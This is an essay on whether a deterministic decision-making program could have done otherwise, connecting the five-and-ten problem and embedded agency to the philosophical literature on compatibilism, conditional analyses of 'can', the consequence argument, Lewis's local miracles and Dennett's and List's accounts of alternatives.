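# Could a deterministic program have done otherwise? Compatibilism and decision counterfactuals

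## A program that will take only one of its options

Compatibilism is the view that free will, or the ability to do otherwise, can exist even if determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens next. Philosophers have mostly debated the two as they apply to people, and asked whether anyone deserves praise or blame for an act that the distant past had already settled. The same puzzle arises in a smaller form for a computer program that compares several actions and carries out one of them. Its code and input fix which one, so the comparison includes actions the program will never take.

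A standard example in decision theory, the study of how to choose well, uses two banknotes. Put a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill in front of a program built to want only money, and let it take one. The program does the following:

1. List the actions: take the five, take the ten.
2. For each action, work out how much money the program would have if it took that action.
3. Return the action with the larger amount.

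The program takes the ten, and nobody disputes that it should. But one of the two statements it compared was "if I take the five, I will have five dollars", and its "if" clause was false before the program started.

Below, an option is an action that the agent treats as open to it while deciding, even if it won't take that action. A decision counterfactual states what would happen if the agent took a given action, and is used to compare that action with others. Step 1 of the program produces options and step 2 produces decision counterfactuals.

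### What determinism means for a program

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls a world deterministic if the state of things at some time, together with natural law, fixes everything that happens afterward. A program's code and input correspond to the earlier state of the world. This makes determinism far easier to establish for a program than for the universe. Barring hardware faults, the money program will return "ten" every time it runs on the same offer, whether or not nature is fundamentally deterministic.

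Determinism differs from fatalism, the idea that certain events will happen whatever anyone does, though people often confuse the two. The money program is not fated to take the ten. It takes the ten because it compared two amounts, and a version that preferred the smaller amount would have taken the five. Determinism also differs from predictability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future, whether or not the laws fix it.

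Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, look like an exception because they often answer the same question differently. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the random element switched off and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens (the word-pieces that a model produces one at a time). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because a server handles many people's requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Batch size was therefore an input that nobody had listed. Once the researchers made the arithmetic independent of it, all 1,000 answers were identical.

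Deliberate randomness can also be counted among the inputs. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define a deterministic language-model system as one that gives the same output, bit for bit, whenever the model, its set-up, the prompt and the starting state of the random sampler are the same. The sampling step is then a deterministic function of its inputs. Even genuine chance would not give a program more of a choice. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, points out that people who flip a coin because they cannot make up their minds are letting the coin toss determine the choice.

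### Three questions in the word "could"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a version of the classic argument against compatibilism: someone who acts of her own free will could have done otherwise; if determinism is true, no one can do otherwise than they actually do; so if determinism is true, no one acts of her own free will. Some compatibilists reply that a determined agent can still be able to do otherwise. Others concede that the agent lacks this ability but say free will doesn't require it. The second reply may be enough to save moral responsibility, but it doesn't help the money program, which still has to assign a value to taking the five-dollar bill.

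Someone who asks whether the program could have taken the five may be asking any of these:

- Is it true to say that the program could have taken the five?
- How did "take the five" get onto the program's list of options?
- What result should the program assign to taking the five, given that it will not take it?

Whether a program could have done otherwise depends on the sense of "could". Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, grants that in one sense of "can", determinism implies that we can do only what we actually do, but sets that sense aside as irrelevant to decision theory. Someone who has fallen out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they believe or want, whereas the way a hiker turns at a junction depends on the hiker's beliefs and desires. Roughly, then, an agent can do whatever some available decision would bring about, and a decision is available if some possible change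 in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. Schwarz adds that AI researchers use decision theory while assuming that an agent's design and inputs make its actions predictable. On this test, the money program could have taken the five, because it would have done so if it had preferred small bills. It could not have taken a twenty, because no change in its preferences would have made one available.

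A program's list of options can be wrong, because an agent can be wrong about what it can do. Schwarz describes an agent who believes that the options are A and B when they are really A and C. A program with a faulty camera might likewise list a twenty that is not there, or miss the ten. A full explanation of how a program builds its list would therefore not show that it can do everything on the list.

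A program can list its options correctly and still be wrong about what would follow from each. LessWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal example, in which a program chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The program supposes that it takes the five. It knows that it is a money-optimiser, so it infers that five dollars must be more money than ten, and concludes that it should take the five. Both bills are available, and the program could, in Schwarz's sense, take either. It misjudges what one of them is worth because it keeps its belief about its own character and gives up its belief that ten dollars is more than five. Most people would do the reverse without noticing that they had chosen which belief to keep. The mistake matters, silly as it looks, because a program that searches for proofs can arrive at taking the five dollars by valid logic.

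We can judge an account of the ability to do otherwise by which of these questions it answers. The old dispute between compatibilists and their opponents is mostly about whether "could" is true. Someone building the money program needs the list and the figures. They might be fully persuaded that the program could have taken the five and still not know how to write step 2.

### Outside the world and inside it

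Step 2 is easy if a programmer types in the figures, such as five dollars for a five-dollar bill. It becomes difficult when the program has to work them out from a description of the world that includes the program itself.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, bring this out with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function: sequences of button presses go in and pictures come out. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing. He is clever enough, though, to hold each possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. If $f(a)$ is the score that follows from action $a$, his whole task is to find

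$$\arg\max_a f(a),$$

that is, the action with the highest score. A function has a value for every permitted input, including the inputs that nobody ever enters. "What would happen if Alexei pressed left?" therefore has an answer even if he never presses left.

Emmy is an embedded agent, which means that she is part of the world she reasons about and is trying to improve. She can therefore reason about her own workings. Which action she takes is a fact about that world, and she takes only one. Demski and Garrabrant say that Emmy does not have a function, only an environment that she is part of.

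For someone in Alexei's position, choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, the function $f$ from choices to dollars received has $f(5)=5$ and $f(10)=10$, so the ten is the better choice. Running the money program inside its world produces one history, in which the program takes the ten and has ten dollars. That history fits this function, but it fits equally well with a function on which $f(5)=0$, or with one on which $f(5)=1{,}000$, in which case the program has just made an expensive mistake. We reject the last two functions by common sense, because a bill keeps its value whoever picks it up. But the program has no rule for rejecting them when its model of the world contains its own code.

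Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, reduce the difficulty to its bones. A deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment is going to select exactly one action, so what "would happen" if it selected another? Most "what if" questions are easier than this one. Suppose that it had rained yesterday: the supposition is false, but it contains no contradiction. Suppose instead that a fixed program, run on a fixed input, returns something other than what it returns. That is more like supposing that seven is an even number. A conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible is called a counterpossible. (A cosmic ray could make the machine hand over the five, but then the hardware would have failed to run the program, and the program's own output would be what it always was.)

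Some counterpossibles seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the conjecture, widely thought false, that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. People can describe how the internet's encryption would collapse if P equalled NP, and the description would seem just as apt after someone proved that it doesn't equal NP. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating such statements that a decision theory could use.

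Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the five-and-ten case seems easy to readers because they are always in Alexei's position. The description sets out two bills and leaves a gap where the agent goes, so the reader can imagine filling it with a different program, one that takes the five. Most of the difficulty is in creating that gap. The program's own model of the world has no gap, because it includes the program's code. Better self-knowledge doesn't help either. Once the program is certain it will take the ten, the usual formula for conditional probability makes it divide by zero when it considers the five. The example interests Demski and Garrabrant because the confusion persists even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger amount of money, not because they expect clever machines to get such choices wrong.

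### Why the program cannot just print its answer

If the code and input already fix the output, comparing the options may seem wasteful, since a program that left out steps 1 and 2 and just printed "ten" would give the same output.

This works for a single offer, but whoever wrote the one-line program had to compare the options first to find out that "ten" was the right thing to print. The program also fails when the offer changes, since it still prints "ten" when the bills on the table are a five and a one. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Possibility and Could-ness* that decision algorithms in general cannot work by directly outputting the only action they can output, and that trying to do so saves no computing power. The algorithm has to suppose that it takes each action, extrapolate the consequences and then choose, because nobody has given it the answer in advance. This claim is too strong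 if it covers everything that acts sensibly. A thermostat compares no options, and a chess program could in principle look up a stored reply to every position, although somebody or something would first have to work out which replies to store.

Lloyd gives a mathematical reason why no shortcut works for every program. Suppose all the programs that answer yes or no are numbered and share a time limit, and that failing to answer within the limit counts as "no". Suppose also that some method could predict, within the same limit, how any of these programs will answer any question. Someone could then build a contrary program that takes a number, uses the method to predict how the program with that number answers when given its own number, and gives the opposite answer. The contrary program also finishes within the limit, so it has a number of its own. When given that number, it answers the opposite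 of what the method predicts, so the method fails. Any fully general method of predicting decisions must therefore sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves.

Lloyd's proof shows that any prediction method that has to work for every decider will be slow for some decisions. It doesn't establish his further claim that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. If a program counts to a billion before comparing two banknotes, for example, a predictor can skip the counting and get the answer sooner.

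Lloyd thinks the lack of a general shortcut explains why people feel free. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, think it may explain the feeling but has little bearing on whether anyone is free. They imagine a machine that scans the flat of a cook named John in perfect detail one night. A computer locked in a safe then simulates the flat, including John, to find out what he will make for breakfast. The simulation might finish before he starts cooking or after he has eaten. Krumm and Müller argue that whether John has free will should not differ between the two cases, so the time a prediction takes cannot determine whether he was free to cook something else.

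## What philosophers have meant by the ability to do otherwise

Whether John the cook could have made something else for breakfast depends on what "could have" means. In 1912 the philosopher G. E. Moore suggested a meaning that a determinist can accept, which is that someone could have done otherwise if they would have done otherwise if they had chosen to. Philosophers call this the conditional analysis because it replaces "could" with "would" and "if".

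Austin (1956), in *Ifs and Cans*, retells Moore's example of a man who could have walked a mile in twenty minutes this morning but could not have run two miles in five, though he did neither. On the conditional analysis, the difference is that he would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, but would have failed at the run even if he had chosen it. Both claims are compatible with determinism, because a different choice would have been a different cause, and determinists expect different causes to have different effects. Moore was not completely convinced by this argument, and Austin thought he was right to hesitate.

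### Trying and missing, and being unable to choose

Austin first objected to the wording, arguing that the "if" in "I can if I choose" does not state a condition. The sentence implies that I can, just as "there are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them" implies that there are biscuits there. An ordinary conditional such as "I panted if I ran" does not imply that I panted. This objection applies to "could have, if I had chosen", which Moore sometimes used, but not to "would have, if I had chosen". Austin even granted some plausibility to a similar analysis, on which "I could have done it" means "I would have succeeded if I had tried".

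Austin's counterexample to that version is a very short putt that he misses. He kicks himself because he could have holed it, and he means in the conditions exactly as they were (a demand that Daniel Dennett, a later compatibilist, rejects). He does not mean that he would have holed it in better conditions, or if he had tried, because he did try. If Austin is right, "could have" is true here and the conditional is false. He anticipated the reply that something must have caused the miss, so he could not have holed it on this occasion. He answered that this faith in causes is foreign to the traditional beliefs contained in the word "can", according to which an ability sometimes fails for no reason. He may be right about the English word, but a determinist can reject the beliefs it contains.

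Roderick Chisholm gave the opposite kind of counterexample, in which the conditional is true and "could have" is false. Suppose a murderer fires a shot. He would not have fired if he had chosen not to, but he could not have chosen that, given his beliefs and desires. Chisholm argues that the murderer then could not have done otherwise, even though Moore's conditional is true of him. To save the analysis, we would have to add that he could have chosen otherwise, which brings back the word the analysis was meant to remove. We could analyse this "could" in the same way, as "he would have chosen otherwise if he had chosen to", but then the same doubt arises about whether he could have chosen to choose otherwise. Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982) reprints Chisholm's essay and the exchange it provoked.

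Bruce Aune replied in 1967 that Chisholm had assumed what he needed to prove. On Moore's analysis, "he would have refrained if he had chosen to" means that he could have refrained, so it cannot be true of a man who could not have refrained. On this view, Chisholm's counterexample is like trying to refute the definition of a brother as a male sibling by imagining a male sibling who is not a brother because he is an only child.

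Keith Lehrer answered Aune the following year with a counterexample. He imagines a bowl of candy that includes small red balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take a red one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose one, so he cannot take one. The story contains no contradiction, and that is enough for Lehrer's argument, because an account of what "can" means has to hold in every possible case.

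Lehrer has the stronger argument, as a small change to the money program shows. Suppose a programmer adds a filter that deletes every five-dollar bill from the list before the program compares anything. The machine still picks up whatever bill the program chooses, so it would still have taken the five if the program had chosen it. But the program would not have chosen the five, however strongly it preferred small bills.

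### Two repairs

In *Mechanical Choices* (2020), the legal philosopher Michael S. Moore tried to repair the analysis by adding a second conditional (List 2022). On his version, the ability to act otherwise requires that the agent would have acted otherwise if she had chosen to, and that she would have chosen to if she had wanted it badly enough. An addict who would resist the drug if she chose to, but who wouldn't choose to however badly she wanted to, fails the second conditional and so no longer counts as able to resist. The filtered money program fails it too.

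List objects that both conditionals can be true even when acting otherwise was impossible. In a deterministic world, the nearest possible situation in which the agent wanted something else badly enough might have a different Big Bang or a failure of a law of nature. The agent could not have reached that situation from the actual past. List admits that the objection relies on incompatibilist intuitions, and that philosophers in G. E. Moore's tradition will not see a problem here.

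Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of ‘Can’*, are more specific about what may differ between the actual world and the imagined one. They hold fixed everything outside the agent that causally affected the act, as well as the agent's "personality frame", which includes skills, powers of reasoning, settled character, and desires about which desires to act on. Other desires may vary if they fit the frame. On their account, the agent could have done otherwise if the agent acts otherwise in some possible world of this kind.

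This account is right about the awkward cases. Lehrer's candy-hater cannot take a red ball, because the aversion is part of the personality frame. Someone who values life above money is not free to refuse an armed robber. Another case, from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, is Smith, who is in a coma. If Smith wanted to get out of bed, he would, because wanting to would mean he was no longer in a coma. Yet he cannot get out of bed. Sekatskaya and Schurz reply that a person in a coma has no personality frame to hold fixed.

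But someone has to decide what goes into the personality frame. Sekatskaya and Schurz say it is an empirical question which impulses are irresistible. We can therefore apply their account correctly to a phobia only once we know whether the person could have overcome it, which is much of what we wanted to find out. They also conclude that mosquitoes and primitive robots are not free, because neither has a personality frame. The money program presumably lacks one too, and so would not be free, but it still has to assign a value to taking the five-dollar bill.

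### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen thought he could show that free will and determinism are incompatible without first settling what "could" means. In his 1975 paper, which Watson also reprints, he describes a judge who can spare a condemned criminal by raising his hand at a certain time, $T$. The judge is healthy, calm and under no pressure. After thinking it over, he keeps his hand down, and the criminal dies.

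Let $P_0$ be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge was born, $P$ a complete description of the world at $T$, and $L$ all the laws of physics. To "render a proposition false" is to do something that is enough to make it false. The argument runs as follows:

1. If determinism is true, $P_0$ and $L$ together entail $P$.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at $T$, $P$ would have been false.
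3. If so, then if the judge could have raised his hand, he could have rendered $P$ false.
4. If he could have rendered $P$ false, and $P_0$ and $L$ together entail $P$, then he could have rendered the combination of $P_0$ and $L$ false.
5. If he could have rendered that combination false, he could have rendered $L$ false.
6. He could not have rendered $L$ false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand.

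Premise 1 follows from the definition of determinism. Premise 2 is true because a raised hand is a different state of the world from a lowered one. Premise 3 is true because raising the hand would have been enough to make $P$ false. Premise 4 is an instance of the general principle that someone who can make a statement false can also make false any statement that entails it.

Van Inwagen supports premise 5 with a comparison. He can falsify the claim that the Spanish Armada lost in 1588 and Peter van Inwagen never visits Alaska, but only by visiting Alaska, because he cannot change what happened to the Armada. Likewise, the judge cannot change the state of the world before the judge's birth, so the judge could falsify a claim combining that state with the laws of nature only by falsifying the laws.

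Premise 6 depends on what counts as a law of physics. Suppose a physicist could build an accelerator that sent protons at twice the speed of light, but nobody ever builds it and nothing ever travels faster than light. Then "nothing travels faster than light" would be true, but it would not be a law of physics.

A defender of the conditional analysis can resist the argument because, as Watson points out, the principle behind premise 4 is unacceptable on Moore's reading of "can". The judge would have raised his hand if he had chosen to, but it does not follow that he would have succeeded if he had chosen to falsify a description of the distant past and the laws of physics. Van Inwagen had already replied that he argued for each premise without assuming anything about the conditional analysis, so if the analysis makes one of them false, that is evidence against the analysis. Neither side can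 persuade the other without an independent reason to accept or reject the principle.

### Breaking a law, and acting so that a law would have been broken

David Lewis replied to van Inwagen in a 1981 paper, "Are We Free to Break the Laws?". Van Inwagen writes in *Thinking about Free Will* that it is "the finest essay that has ever been written in defense of compatibilism".

Lewis distinguishes two senses of "he could have rendered a law false". In the strong sense, the judge could have done something that would itself have broken a law or caused something else to break one. Throwing a stone faster than light would be an example. In the weak sense, the judge could have done something such that, if he had done it, a law would have been broken, though not necessarily by his act or its effects. Lewis holds that people in a deterministic world often have the weak ability but never the strong one.

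Lewis uses his theory of counterfactuals to explain what else would have broken the law. On this theory, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the possible world most similar to ours where A happens. *Local Miracle Compatibilism* (Beebee, 2003) sets out how Lewis measures similarity. It matters most to avoid large and widespread breaches of our laws, next to match our history exactly for as long as possible, and then to avoid small breaches. Beebee imagines someone at a desk and asks what would have happened if they had arrived at the pub in ten minutes' time. In one possible world, they sit there until the last tenth of a second, vanish, and reappear in the pub's doorway. In another, a few extra neurons fire after five minutes, they feel a strong desire for beer, and they walk. The first world matches our history for longer, but it requires a far bigger breach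 of our laws, so the second is more similar to ours.

The judge's case works the same way. In the nearest world where he raises his hand, everything matches our world until shortly before $T$, when a small event that our laws forbid happens in his brain. Lewis calls this event a miracle only relative to our laws, because it breaks no law of the world where it occurs. After that, the hand goes up in accordance with the laws.

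Lewis therefore rejects premise 6 if the argument uses the weak sense. The judge could have done something such that a law would have been broken, though the break would have occurred in his neurons and not in the raising of his hand. In the strong sense, premise 6 is true but premise 5 fails, because raising the hand conflicts with $P_0$ and $L$ together, not with $L$ alone. Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, identifies the general principle that Lewis has to deny: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did, then I can make B happen.

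Van Inwagen answered in 2004 that even the weak ability amounts to a power to perform miracles. He defined a miracle as any event inconsistent with the whole truth about the past and the laws, and the raised hand would be one. *Are we free to work miracles?* replies that this definition is too broad, because the lawful effects of a miracle are not themselves miracles. That seems right, since if a miracle started a fire, the ash would not be a second miracle.

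Beebee raises the harder question of whether any view of the laws of nature supports both halves of Lewis's position. Followers of David Hume take laws to be summaries of what happens. On that view the laws do not constrain anyone, so it is easy to see why the judge can raise his hand, but hard to see why he could not also perform a miracle. Other philosophers think the laws do constrain events, in which case nobody can perform a miracle or do anything that would require one. In a later talk, *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* (2018), Beebee agrees with Lewis that acting freely in a deterministic world does not require the ability to perform miracles. But Lewis's view of laws still leaves him unable to rule out that we have that ability. Beebee's remedy is a broadly conditional account of abilities, not far from the one Moore started with a century earlier.

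Lewis holds that if the judge had raised his hand, some actual law of nature would not have held, but not all compatibilists agree. On one version of Sekatskaya and Schurz's account, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been different, all the way back to the Big Bang. So two people can agree that the judge could have raised his hand and disagree about what else would have been different if he had. Later writers have devised bets whose payoffs depend on which of them is right.

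### If the program had chosen the five

Lewis's reply applies easily to the machine that runs the money program. In some possible world, a small miracle in one transistor makes the machine pick up the five. But that would be a hardware fault, like the cosmic ray, not a choice by the program.

Applied to the program, Moore's analysis reads: it could have taken the five, because it would have taken the five if it had chosen the five. Something would have to be different for the program to choose the five, and there are four candidates:

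- the input;
- the program's preferences;
- its code;
- its output alone, with the input, preferences and code all as they are.

If we change the input to a five and a one, the same program returns "five", as anyone can confirm by running it. But this result concerns a different offer and would be a bad guide to the original one. A program that reasoned "if I had taken the five, the other bill would have been a one" would conclude that the five was the best it could get.

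A program with different preferences is also possible. If the program reads its goal from a settings file, somebody can change "more money" to "less money" without changing the instructions, and the program will then take the five. Schwarz's test for "could" allows this change. Both bills are still on the table, so the altered program ends up with five dollars, and the original program can compare that sum with ten and get the right answer. This works only because nothing else in the example depends on the program's preferences. Suppose a sponsor gives a hundred dollars to every machine built to prefer small bills. The altered program takes the five and ends up with a hundred and five dollars. The original program would not have received the bonus by taking the five, so it would be mistaken to count on it.

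Many programs have no settings file, so changing their preferences means changing their code. In a similar example, Moore suggests that "the ship could have gone faster" means that she would have gone faster if her officers had chosen. Austin remarks that this is no longer the same analysis, because somebody else is now choosing, and they choose to open the throttle. Programmers are in the officers' position. They could have written a program that returns the smaller amount, one that prints "five" whatever the offer, or one that misreads a ten as a one. All of these programs take the five from this table but behave differently given other offers, so "if the code had been different" does not specify which one is meant.

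That leaves the same code, with the same preferences and the same input, returning a different output. Write $C$ for the code and $x$ for everything it is given, including its preferences. The instructions lead in a finite number of steps to

$$C(x) = 10.$$

Suppose that $C(x) = 5$ as well. Then $5 = 10$, which is a contradiction. Lewis's miracles do not remove it, because a small event in a brain or a transistor can violate a law of physics but cannot change the answer to a calculation. There is no possible world in which this program returns "five" on this input, so the supposition is a counterpossible.

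The usual theory of conditionals, due to Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, gives a useless result here. As List explains, "if P were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in all the nearest possible worlds where P holds. If there are no such worlds, the conditional is automatically true. It is then true that the program would have taken the five if it had returned "five", and also that it would have taken a twenty if it had returned "twenty", although there is no twenty on the table. On Moore's analysis, the program would be able to take any bill. It would also be true that taking the five would leave the program with five dollars, that it would leave it with nothing, and that it would leave it with a thousand.

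An embedded agent that knows its own code, preferences and input cannot avoid this reading just by using what it knows, because every other reading changes one of those three things. Its programmer could tell it to imagine a different input, different preferences or different code, but Moore's analysis gives no reason to prefer one of these to another. Moore took it as obvious what people would do if they chose to walk a mile, and for people it usually is. His conditional also only links choosing the five to taking the five, whereas step 2 of the money program depends on what would follow from taking it. That requires a second counterfactual, and Moore's analysis has no method for evaluating either one.

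## Dennett and List on how a determined agent can have alternatives

Moore's conditional is about what an agent would have done if it had chosen differently, but it gives no reason to imagine one change to the agent rather than another. Daniel Dennett, a well-known American compatibilist, thought the right change to imagine depends on why we are asking whether the agent could have done otherwise. He made two claims about this ability that are easy to confuse, though we can accept either and reject the other. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he argued that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done anything else. Later, with Christopher Taylor, he argued that people in a deterministic world often could have done something else.

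### Luther, and an experiment nobody needs

Dennett's example for the 1984 claim is the church reformer Martin Luther. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) recounts that Luther had to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church, and that he reaffirmed it, allegedly saying "Here I stand; I can do no other". We don't take this as an excuse. We treat the decision as Luther's own, and Dennett concludes that responsibility does not require an alternative.

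List, a philosopher in Munich who thinks that free will does require alternatives, holds that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. This seems the better reading, since a man who was literally unable to recant would have had no temptation to resist. But it only undercuts Dennett's example, and someone might still be responsible for an action in another case where they really had no alternative.

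Dennett argues more generally that people who ask whether someone could have done otherwise never want to know what would happen in exactly the same state. Suppose a surgeon makes a bad cut. The hospital wants to know whether she is likely to do it again with other patients, and whether training would help. It couldn't work out either from the fact that an exact copy of her, in an exact copy of the operating theatre, would make the same cut. Nor could anyone run the experiment, because a surgeon who goes through the same operation twice remembers the first one. Fischer's (2003) review of Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* quotes his claim that no serious investigator of possibility works this way.

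"Never" is a little too strong for programs, because we can return a program to the same state. Repeated runs at Thinking Machines revealed an unlisted input this way. Once the researchers controlled for it, they would have learned nothing from more repeats about what else the model could do.

### Similar circumstances, not identical ones

The later claim concerns the meaning of "could". Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, begin with possible worlds, which they treat as complete descriptions of how matter might fill space over time. In their simplest version, a world is a function that gives each point in space at each moment a 1 if there is matter there and a 0 if there isn't. To decide whether something could have happened, we choose a set of worlds, $X$, and look for it there:

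$$\text{could}_X(p) \iff p \text{ is true in at least one world in } X.$$

The dispute is then about which worlds belong in $X$. On the narrow reading, $X$ contains only worlds that share our laws of nature and exactly match our world at some moment before the event. If determinism is true, only our own world qualifies, so nothing else could have happened. On the wide reading, $X$ also contains worlds that differ slightly from ours at that moment.

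Taylor and Dennett apply this to Austin's missed putt. If the set $X$ is too large, it includes worlds in which a hopeless golfer has had years of lessons, and then almost anyone could have holed the putt. If $X$ contains only exact copies of the situation, Austin misses every time. They want a set in between, and they accept that "similar" is vague and that logic alone can't settle which set to use. Austin had ruled out any change in the conditions, but he also wrote that further experiments might confirm that he could have holed it. Any further experiment would be another putt under slightly different conditions, so his evidence about the ability would have to come from similar conditions rather than identical ones.

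Steward (2006) reports another of Dennett's examples in *Determinism and Inevitability*. A steamship travelling at 20 knots may be able to do 25. On the narrow reading of "can", the ship can do only 20, which would make the word useless to someone buying a steamship.

### Two chess programs

Taylor and Dennett also imagine a computer on which two chess programs play each other over and over. They want to know how one program could have castled and the other could not, when both are deterministic. (Castling is a single move of the king and a rook that usually makes the king safer.) Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, a critical commentary, quotes the start of the passage. With some details filled in, the comparison goes like this:

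1. Each program weighs up its moves. When it has no good reason to prefer one, it uses the next number from a pseudo-random generator, which calculates a sequence that looks random but follows entirely from its starting value.
2. Nobody resets the generator between games. The second game begins where the first one left off in the sequence, so the programs break ties differently and a different game follows.
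3. After a thousand games, somebody turns the computer off, restarts it and runs everything again. The same thousand games follow, move for move.
4. In one of these games, program A and program B each pass up a chance to castle. A rated castling level with another move, and the next pseudo-random number favoured the other move. B's programmer forgot to include castling, so B never considers it.

The rules and the code of both programs stay the same from game to game, but the state of the generator varies, and so do the positions the programs reach. To find out whether A could have castled, we look at games in which the generator's number was different, or in which a pawn stood one square further on. A castles in some of these games, but B castles in none, and somebody would have to rewrite B before it did. So A could have castled and B could not, even though the computer's starting state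 determined every move either program made.

On the narrow reading, it is true that neither program could have castled, but this leaves out a difference between A and B that anyone choosing or repairing a chess program would want to know about. The difference is in their code, and a programmer could find it there without playing another game.

Information Philosopher objects that a computer with a source of genuine randomness, such as a Geiger counter, would not repeat the same series after a restart. That is correct, but it doesn't affect the comparison, because with a Geiger counter A would still castle sometimes and B never would.

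### Dodging in the Game of Life

Dennett argued in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that determinism does not make everything inevitable. His example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway and played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on at the next step. Otherwise it will be off. The starting pattern therefore determines everything that follows.

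Some patterns hold together as they go. A "glider" is a group of five cells that travels across the grid. An "eater" can destroy a glider that runs into it, in four steps, and then repair itself. People who build large patterns think in terms of gliders and eaters, and hardly at all about single cells. They also look for parts that can survive collisions by moving away, deflecting attackers or eating them. Dennett counts such patterns as avoiders, and argues as follows:

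1. In some deterministic worlds, there are avoiders that avoid harms.
2. Whatever something avoids is avoidable, or "evitable".
3. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
4. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

Dennett has an imaginary critic, Conrad, object that real avoidance means changing something that was going to happen into something that doesn't. Nothing in the Game of Life does that, but Dennett replies that people don't either. Someone who ducks a baseball has avoided it, even though it was never really going to hit them, because the sight of it was always going to make them duck.

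Steward grants this reply for the sake of argument and asks what the conclusion means. If it means that the collisions that never happened were not inevitable, no incompatibilist will disagree, since only something that happens can have been inevitable. If it means that the actual course of events was not inevitable, because a collision could have happened, then the argument needs the wide "could", and "inevitable" must also have a wide and a narrow sense. Determinism does not make everything inevitable in the wide sense, but it plainly does in the narrow sense, since Dennett himself defines determinism as there being exactly one physically possible future at any instant.

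Dennett tries to rule out the narrow sense of "inevitable" by appealing to the word's origin. He says it means unavoidable, and that it makes no sense to ask what the universe can avoid, because the universe isn't trying to avoid anything. Steward answers that words come to be used in ways their origins don't support. "Impossible" comes from a verb meaning "to be able", yet we apply it to many things that have no abilities. She is right, and Dennett's argument proves less than he wanted. It does show that some patterns are good at surviving collisions and others are not, which is the same kind of difference as the one between A and B.

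Steward also doubts that "could have" is a claim about similar worlds. Suppose a duck's quacking gave Austin the idea of trying a putt, but also put him off while he was putting. In most similar worlds without the quacking he never tries the putt, so it is false that he would very likely have holed it if the duck had kept quiet. Yet he could have holed it, because he was a good golfer and the putt was short. So "could have" doesn't require success in most similar worlds. It does require more than success in one, because even a hopeless golfer will hole a short putt by luck in some similar world. Steward concludes that when we say Austin could have holed the putt, we credit the actual Austin with an ability, and that we can use similar worlds only to check what the ability would have led to.

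Steward concludes from this that we would need a very good reason to think determinism might be true, since people plainly could have done things they did not do, and determinism allows only one physically possible future. That is arguable for people, but we already have such a reason for a program, because we can run it again and get the same output. Steward grants that the Game of Life may contain no alternative possibilities, and would presumably have to say the same of the chess programs. She could still say that A has an ability to castle that B lacks, but not that A has a possible future in which it castles.

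### Getting there from here

Fischer agrees with Dennett that determinism is compatible with responsibility, and that scientists often need a wide notion of possibility, partly because they rarely know all the details of the past. But he thinks Dennett changes the subject when he applies this wide notion to freedom. When people think of several paths as open to them, they picture those paths branching off from their actual past, under the actual laws of nature. A benefit on one of those paths is relevant to a decision only if the agent can "get there from here", and it isn't enough that somebody with a slightly different past would have got there.

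Dennett had anticipated this in the passage that Fischer quotes. He says that an answer to the narrow question could not satisfy anyone's curiosity, so those who think that "real" possibility is narrow must explain why, or at least why it should interest us. Fischer replies that the narrow picture is part of common sense and that philosophers have worried about it for thousands of years. Neither has conceded since. In 2020 the journal *Analysis* published a paper by Gustafsson against Taylor and Dennett's attack on the consequence argument. Taylor and Dennett announced a rebuttal in *Lovers of the Consequence argument* and said that the journal would not consider it because nobody could disguise who had written it.

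Dennett has the better case when someone is studying the agent from outside. Knowing that B was bound to play as it did doesn't help a programmer repair it. But Fischer's remark about benefits matters to an agent that is still deciding. The money program cannot reach the sponsor's bonus for machines that prefer small bills from its actual situation. If it applied Fischer's picture strictly, however, it would find a single path and have nothing to compare. It has to hold enough of its situation fixed to rule out the sponsor's money, and leave enough open to allow more than one action. The word "similar" is too vague for a programmer to work out from it what to hold fixed.

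### One agent-level state, several machine states

List keeps the agent's actual state fixed but describes it in less detail. We can describe a computer at the micro-level, as binary operations in logic gates, or at the macro-level, in terms of what the system believes, wants and chooses. A deterministic program can do only one thing given its full micro-state. But many micro-states can realise the same macro-state, and they may lead to different actions, so more than one action may be possible given only the macro-state. List argues that a system can therefore be deterministic at the lower level and indeterministic at the higher one. He thinks the higher level is the relevant one for free will if the system is best explained as an agent that makes choices.

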